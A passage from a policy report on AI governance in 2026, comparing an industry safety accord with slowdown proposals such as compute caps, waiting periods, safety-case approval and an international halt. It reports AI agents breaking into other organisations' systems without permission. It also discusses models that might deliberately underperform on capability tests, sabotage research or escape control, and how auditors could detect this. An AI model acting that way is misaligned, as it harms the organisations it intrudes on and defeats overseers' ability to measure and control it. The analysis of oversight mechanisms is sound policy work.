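The accord contributed little to the bill's defeat. Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that he preferred a role for "independent judges", and that federal standards also had to address the patchwork of state laws. He was working on his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader. Broader talks between the parties were already in trouble. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that morning, before the signing, that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Trump also opposed new legislation.

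There are signs that the accord could take the place of a law. Asked about legislation after the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's principles but did not commit to writing a bill. David Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted as a claim that the mission was accomplished. Legislators can point to the accord without having to vote for anything costly, which is the motive one would expect from the carbon tax experiments.

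Others, including Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, called it a start. Its text says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ...". Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, wanted the industry to work out which rules it could operate under, perhaps leading to some form of certification. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing the AI safety bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it* (Belmore, 2026).

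The accord probably did little at first to reduce the chance of a strict federal law, which was already poor in the autumn of 2026 because the president was opposed and the parties were divided. That could change if the president's position shifts or another incident alarms Congress. Legislators might then decide that an accord that already has auditors, committees and a timetable is enough without a law.

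### Did incidents do more than agreements?

Accidents influenced the accord's timing more than any earlier promise did. Duball traces the latest push for safety to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. Mascellino links these disclosures to the accord's clause on models that hack.

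Companies, standards bodies and the drafters of the European code had worked out the rest of the text, on safety teams, outside assessors and board oversight, before any of these break-ins. As with the test ban treaty of 1963, a scare seems to have prompted governments and companies to act when they did, and earlier work determined what they could agree on quickly.

Lawmakers sometimes acted without a scare. The European code and the laws in California and New York all came before the incidents of 2026, and all have more force than the accord that followed the incidents. So far, the worst run of safety failures in the industry's history has produced a national agreement with no penalties. The incidents may have been too small to overcome the objections of Trump and Cruz. Nobody is known to have died in them, whereas the disasters that led to INPO's inspections and the Bangladesh Accord frightened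 or killed many people.

Laws that require incident reports may also increase the pressure that incidents put on companies. A break-in creates pressure only if people hear about it, and these laws make it harder to keep one quiet. It isn't clear how much the laws contributed to the disclosures of 2026, since the victims knew about some of the break-ins and would probably have talked anyway.

State law could also supply a penalty, which the accord lacks. Duball describes a California class action over the Hugging Face break-in that accuses OpenAI of violating the state's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs also cite the 2025 transparency law to argue that OpenAI can't use the defense that its agents acted on their own. If they win, a law requiring developers to publish safety policies will have helped hold one liable for what its models did.

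## How do the slowdown proposals of late 2026 compare, and is there time to build on them?

The slowdown plans discussed in late 2026 range from letting outsiders into AI companies to halting frontier development worldwide. The table compares the main ones. Most of the estimated delays come from the AI Futures Project, whose members want a much longer slowdown than the companies do. Its estimates come from a model in which AI systems gradually take over AI research, leading to an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress as AI systems build better AI systems.

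| Proposal | What outsiders must verify | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | That they really have an employee's access | None directly |
| Verified compute allocation disclosures | How a company uses its chips, and that it has no others | None directly |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The same, plus which work improves capabilities | About a year |
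| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Which models do research inside the company, and how old they are | About two months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | The same | About two weeks |
| Safety-case approval | Whether the argument for safety is sound | Depends on the assessors |
| MIRI's international halt | Where AI chips are, what they are doing, and what researchers are working on | As long as the halt lasts |

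The one-year figure is a delay to the intelligence explosion, while the figures for waiting periods are delays to the full automation of AI research, so they are only roughly comparable.

### Evaluators and compute accounts

In September Amodei proposed first embedding evaluators at every frontier company, then setting common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would check, among other things, whether each company kept its safety commitments. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Amodei called the evaluators the "key step" in making any slowdown promise verifiable.

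Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR found in November that AI was helping the company's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI itself, but *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute too, and that compute accounts for much of the gain. Keeping the newest models out of research would slow progress a lot if AI labour is the main cause, but a cap on compute would do more if the main cause is compute.

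Evaluators also need to know what all of a company's chips are doing, which is the purpose of verified compute allocation disclosures. Larsen and Dean would have each company log every job with its chip-hours, owner, and the model or data it used. The company would convert chip-hours on different types of chip into a single unit, and people and AI systems would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company might then publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Each report would include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.

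Each report would also describe about 30 projects that the company had not counted as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 2% of this compute went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 45% of the time, and six reports over three months would include at least one 97% of the time. The method works only if the descriptions are honest and readers can recognise capabilities research when they see it.

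Larsen and Dean would first put the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial reports or another place where false statements carry serious penalties.

### A cap on compute for capabilities research

A cap on capabilities research uses the same accounts and adds a limit on the share of compute it can take. In Larsen and Dean's sample report, that share is 64%, so a 15% cap would cut it by more than three-quarters. They call their one-year estimate rough and would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement.

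A formula that Tadepalli borrows from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, gives a rough idea of the effect. It makes software progress proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour stays the same and compute falls from 64% to 15% of the total, progress falls to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52%, of its former speed. The true slowdown would probably be larger, because AI systems now do part of the labour and need compute to do it.

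Larsen and Dean don't think their basic accounting method could withstand companies with a strong motive to cheat. They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6 percentage points with additional safeguards. If a company under a 15% cap really used 21%, the formula puts progress at 61% of full speed instead of 52%, so most of the slowdown would remain. But the 6-point figure is their own estimate, and nobody has yet tested the system at a frontier company.

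The compute cap reduces the need to choose between modest terms that outsiders can check and ambitious ones that they can't, because the same auditors could check a mild cap of 60% or a severe one of 15%. Audit error is a serious problem only when the cap is very low. Within the United States, the main obstacle to a strong cap is therefore its cost to companies.

However, a company could obey a cap and still build a model it can't control, because a cap only limits the speed of research. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says limits on resources are popular because they are easy to measure and accept, but thinks companies could game them fairly easily. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, which may suit Meta commercially anyway.

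A percentage cap also allows more research compute as a company buys more chips. If its total compute tripled every year, a company that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would be back to its original amount of research compute in about 16 months. To avoid this, Westover suggests limiting research to 10% of what companies were spending on compute at the end of 2026. That fixed amount would become a smaller share of a company's compute as the company grew.

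Gan's economic model gives a different reason to doubt the value of a cap. In the model, if a regulator limits how much service customers can lose, moving some of the customers' compute to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe almost as much as the best of the tested rules that also cut capabilities research. The difference is less than one percentage point. A cap might therefore be less valuable than the length of the delay suggests, at least for such a regulator.

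### Waiting periods

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei suggested that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait considerably. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times took as a sign of pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei replied that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic might lengthen its own.

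Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimate assumes that companies keep following the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

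An example with invented numbers shows why the delay grows. Suppose each new generation of model takes 12 months of unaided human research, and each generation doubles the speed of research on the next. The table shows how many months each generation takes with no rule, with a two-month wait, and with a cap that halves research speed throughout.

| Generation | No rule | Two-month wait | Research at half speed |
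|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Second | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Total | 22.5 | 25.5 | 45 |

During the wait, researchers use the previous model and work half as fast as they otherwise could, so they lose one month per generation. That month hardly matters at first, but it makes the fourth generation take two-thirds longer. The cap, by contrast, causes most of its delay early, when the models are least dangerous.

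The AI Futures Project found the same pattern in its own model. The project would prefer a much longer wait, perhaps nine months, while Westover suggests six. A wait slows research and gives people time to examine a new AI model before it can sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. The public would probably also get to use new models before the company used them to speed up its research. People who doubt that AI progress will run away have less reason to object to a wait, because they would expect to lose little by it.

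elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The cap would slow progress immediately and the wait would matter more later. The comparison comes from the AI Futures Project's own circle, so it isn't independent support for the group's estimates.

A waiting period still requires records of how a company uses its compute. According to Lifland, auditors would have to confirm that no machine inside the company was using a restricted model for research, and that the company wasn't getting the same help from outside models. They would also have to decide what counted as helping with AI research.

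Delaying a training run is a much weaker measure if the rest of the research continues. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lifland's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and then use all the improvements at once. Still, Amodei said the delay had helped Anthropic move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, a benefit that Lifland's model doesn't count.

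### Approval by safety case

Under safety-case approval, a company must convince outside assessors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If it can't, it has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns. The AI Futures Project's version would have several assessors estimate each company's risk and cap the average at, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. Three companies at that limit would together reach a 40% chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. That is an alarming target. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. But the group's example puts the risk at 75% if development continues at full speed.

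In August the group still considered a risk limit the ideal system, if assessors could run it well. A constant cap slows safe and dangerous work alike, whereas a risk limit becomes strict when the danger is high. A risk limit also rewards companies for choosing safer designs, such as models whose reasoning people can read, and for withdrawing a model that misbehaves.

By November, Westover was warning on the group's blog that approval would become a rubber stamp for dangerous work, because assessors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to let work continue. Westover also warned that approval would come too late. Thieves could steal a company's methods before it had a finished model to assess, and a company that waited until the last moment to stop might find stopping harder than expected. Companies might also release fewer models and run fewer risky tests to avoid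 failing, leaving the public less informed.

No government has tried this system on frontier AI, so Westover's forecast is untested. The forecast also counts against relying on approval as the main way to slow AI development, but not against assessing risk. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model's release and its use inside the company. Lifland agrees, reasoning that officials will have to make disputed judgements but that leaving the decision to the companies would be worse. A cap could then set the normal speed of research, and officials could block models that looked especially dangerous.

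### MIRI's verified halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to stay in monitored buildings.

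Limits on training computation would not be enough, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds a year. After three years, a training run at the legal limit could match one that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

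Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed would take years to develop. But inspectors could make up for much of this delay if governments let them into data centres, where they could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras. Governments would have to choose between waiting for less intrusive technology and accepting more intrusive inspections now, much as they did in arms control.

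The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues would end it only under conditions such as years of proven success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse. They admit that there is no political will for this yet, so they also describe stages that begin with confidence building and transparency. Even the most ambitious of these proposals therefore starts with a modest step. MIRI and Amodei disagree much more about the end goal than about whether to start with inspection.

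### Does Amodei's plan go far enough?

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. They can learn much more from current models, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. The second essay still rejects a pause, arguing that it is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies can make AI safe. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

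Lifland supports the evaluators, the mandatory tests and the risk assessments, but doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent system. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would need an agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

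Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful companies can make AI safe, and considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He agrees with Amodei, though, that any federal law should be mainly a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Under those terms, a weak federal law would be less likely to crowd out stronger state laws.

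Both sides have reason to want evaluators, since a pause would need them as much as a speed limit would. They disagree mostly about how long alignment research will take, which nobody can currently measure. A cap and a waiting period might provide most of the time needed if Amodei's estimate of a year or two is right, but if Lifland is right, they are useful only as preparation for an international agreement. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, and Anthropic's choice of 14 days suggests that even a company that favours restraint will not slow down much on its own.

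### Is there time for a ratchet?

Earlier agreements took years to become strong. The rules on CFCs took five years to go from a partial cut to a complete phase-out, while American and Soviet missile agreements took 19 years to go from counting launchers to counting warheads. An AI agreement that began in January 2027 and moved as quickly as the CFC rules would reach full strength in 2032.

In August, members of the AI Futures Project gave median forecasts ranging from 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates coding. Leicht wrote in November that the idea of breakaway progress in 2027 had recently become more popular and credible, though its strongest version was still disputed. On any of these forecasts, strengthening a weak agreement step by step at the speed of past treaties would take too long, even if a cap added one year.

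The direction of these forecasts matters more than their age. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent forecasts with median dates for automated AI research between 2028 and 2033. Even the latest of those dates left little more time than the CFC rules had needed.

Much of that time was spent waiting for politics to change, and governments could move quickly once it did. Gorbachev, for example, answered Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons within eight days. A national government can also act without a treaty. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could order a temporary pause today with little preparation, though more preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

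If only the United States slowed down, China would eventually catch up. The group estimated in August that the United States was four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to close the gap if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods that their progress would slow without new ones. After that, the United States would have to resume development, accept losing its lead or reach an agreement with China.

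Waiting could also make verification harder. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a model that can automate AI research, controlling training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to monitor how people use existing models, which would take more invasive inspections. That strengthens the case for developing audits early, but there is little reason to expect the usual sequence of treaties to finish in time.

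### Terms that tighten automatically

An agreement could avoid some of this delay by including its later steps from the start. For example, companies might publish audited accounts in January 2027, accept a 40% cap on capabilities research in July, and lower it to 15% in January 2028 unless a large majority objected. The Montreal Protocol's second cut in CFCs worked in roughly this way. A fixed schedule is easy to check, but it can't adapt to surprises. The strict cap would arrive too late if AI automated research in 2027, and earlier than necessary if automation took until 2030.

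A capability trigger would adapt better. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure models' capabilities and adjust the compute rules to match, keeping some tests private so that companies couldn't train for them. A company might still make a model perform badly on purpose to avoid stricter rules, but the group expects auditors to detect this, for example by training the model further on the tested tasks to see what it can really do. A trigger that relied on quarterly tests could also respond too late. Leicht has a similar worry about what could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

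Westover warns that a promise to stop once AI becomes dangerous could also take everyone by surprise, leaving little time to negotiate internationally. The AI Futures Project adds that a government might change its mind, or that people might still be arguing about whether AI had reached the trigger after it had passed a more dangerous level. Anthropic's original promise to pause had this kind of trigger, and the company later removed it. A trigger that the company can't change by itself would be more credible.

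A rule that tightened on a fixed date or at a set capability level, whichever came first, would probably work better than a rule that used only one of these conditions. Suppose automated coding is equally likely to arrive in each year from 2027 to 2030. A strict cap that starts at the beginning of 2029 would then have a 50% chance of starting too late. Adding a capability trigger would reduce that chance to 10% if auditors were 80% likely to notice an earlier arrival in time, but only to 30% if they were 40% likely to, which is still a high risk.

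Waiting periods tighten to some extent without a new vote or measurement. In the example above, the two-month wait slowed the second generation by a sixth and the fourth by two-thirds. Amodei's proposal to let an agency lengthen the wait adds flexibility, though it relies on officials to act quickly and resist pressure.

None of these devices makes a strong agreement easy to reach. A company that would refuse a 15% cap today has nearly as much reason to refuse one that starts automatically in a year. But a company that expects the danger to grow, or isn't sure how soon it will, may accept a strict rule that applies only when AI reaches a certain level. Automatic terms can therefore replace some later negotiations, but only if companies or legislators accept the stronger terms at the start.

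### Antitrust limits on a pact

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could count as such a limit. In September, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that their public agreement to "pace the frontier" illegally restrained competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) adds that the suit concerns possible harm to paying subscribers. The companies' chief executives had endorsed Amodei's essay without agreeing on what "slow" meant, so it is doubtful that they had made an agreement at all, but a pact that set a numerical limit would be easier to challenge under antitrust law.

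AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The companies do have a conflict of interest, because a slowdown agreed among today's leaders could protect their position as well as the public. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether existing law can distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion or whether such cooperation needs special protection.

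The proposals carry different antitrust risks. A company can admit evaluators, publish its compute accounts or adopt a 14-day wait on its own. A joint promise to cap research looks much more like a restriction on output. If the government imposed the cap by law, the companies would not need to agree among themselves. Antitrust law therefore gives companies a reason to take modest steps alone and leave stronger ones to governments. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

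Companies can still influence one another without a pact. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name a practice to fit in. This pressure could fairly easily lead other companies to use evaluators or report their compute. It is less likely to lead them to cut research deeply, because that would make them less attractive to many of the same recruits.

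### Can a long pause stay stable?

A long pause could make an eventual race more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this argument about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Under Plan A, the two countries would stop improving AI software in about 2030 but keep building chips, so total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

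The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5², or 25, times faster than without the pause, and a process that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be 5⁴, or about 600, times faster, and the same process could take less than a day. New algorithms would also accumulate, because researchers could publish them even when the rules banned companies from using them.

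Each country would then have a strong reason to cheat before the other did. Plan A is meant to prevent this by placing each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy the other's data centres, since it would lose its own in return, and much of both economies would depend on these data centres.

How much this matters depends on how likely catastrophe is without a pause. If it is already 99% likely, a faster explosion could hardly make things worse. If it is 10% likely, and a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an explosion altogether, the pause could make things much worse. Despite these problems, Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A.

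The objection applies less to a short cap. A company that abandoned a 15% cap and went back to 64% would have about four times as much compute for research. By the same rule of thumb, it would progress nearly three times as fast, plus whatever it gained from chips bought in the meantime. That risk is serious but far smaller than the risk after a decade of construction.

MIRI's halt would restrict research as well as training, so fewer unused algorithms would accumulate. But it would leave existing chips in place, and Scher and colleagues concede that a country might use them to break out quickly, a risk they accept so that people can keep using today's AI. Forethought leans towards the opposite of Plan A. Its approach would freeze the construction of chips and chip factories first and let software improve slowly. Governments could later allow more chips if that turned out to be safer, but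 they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres once companies had built them.
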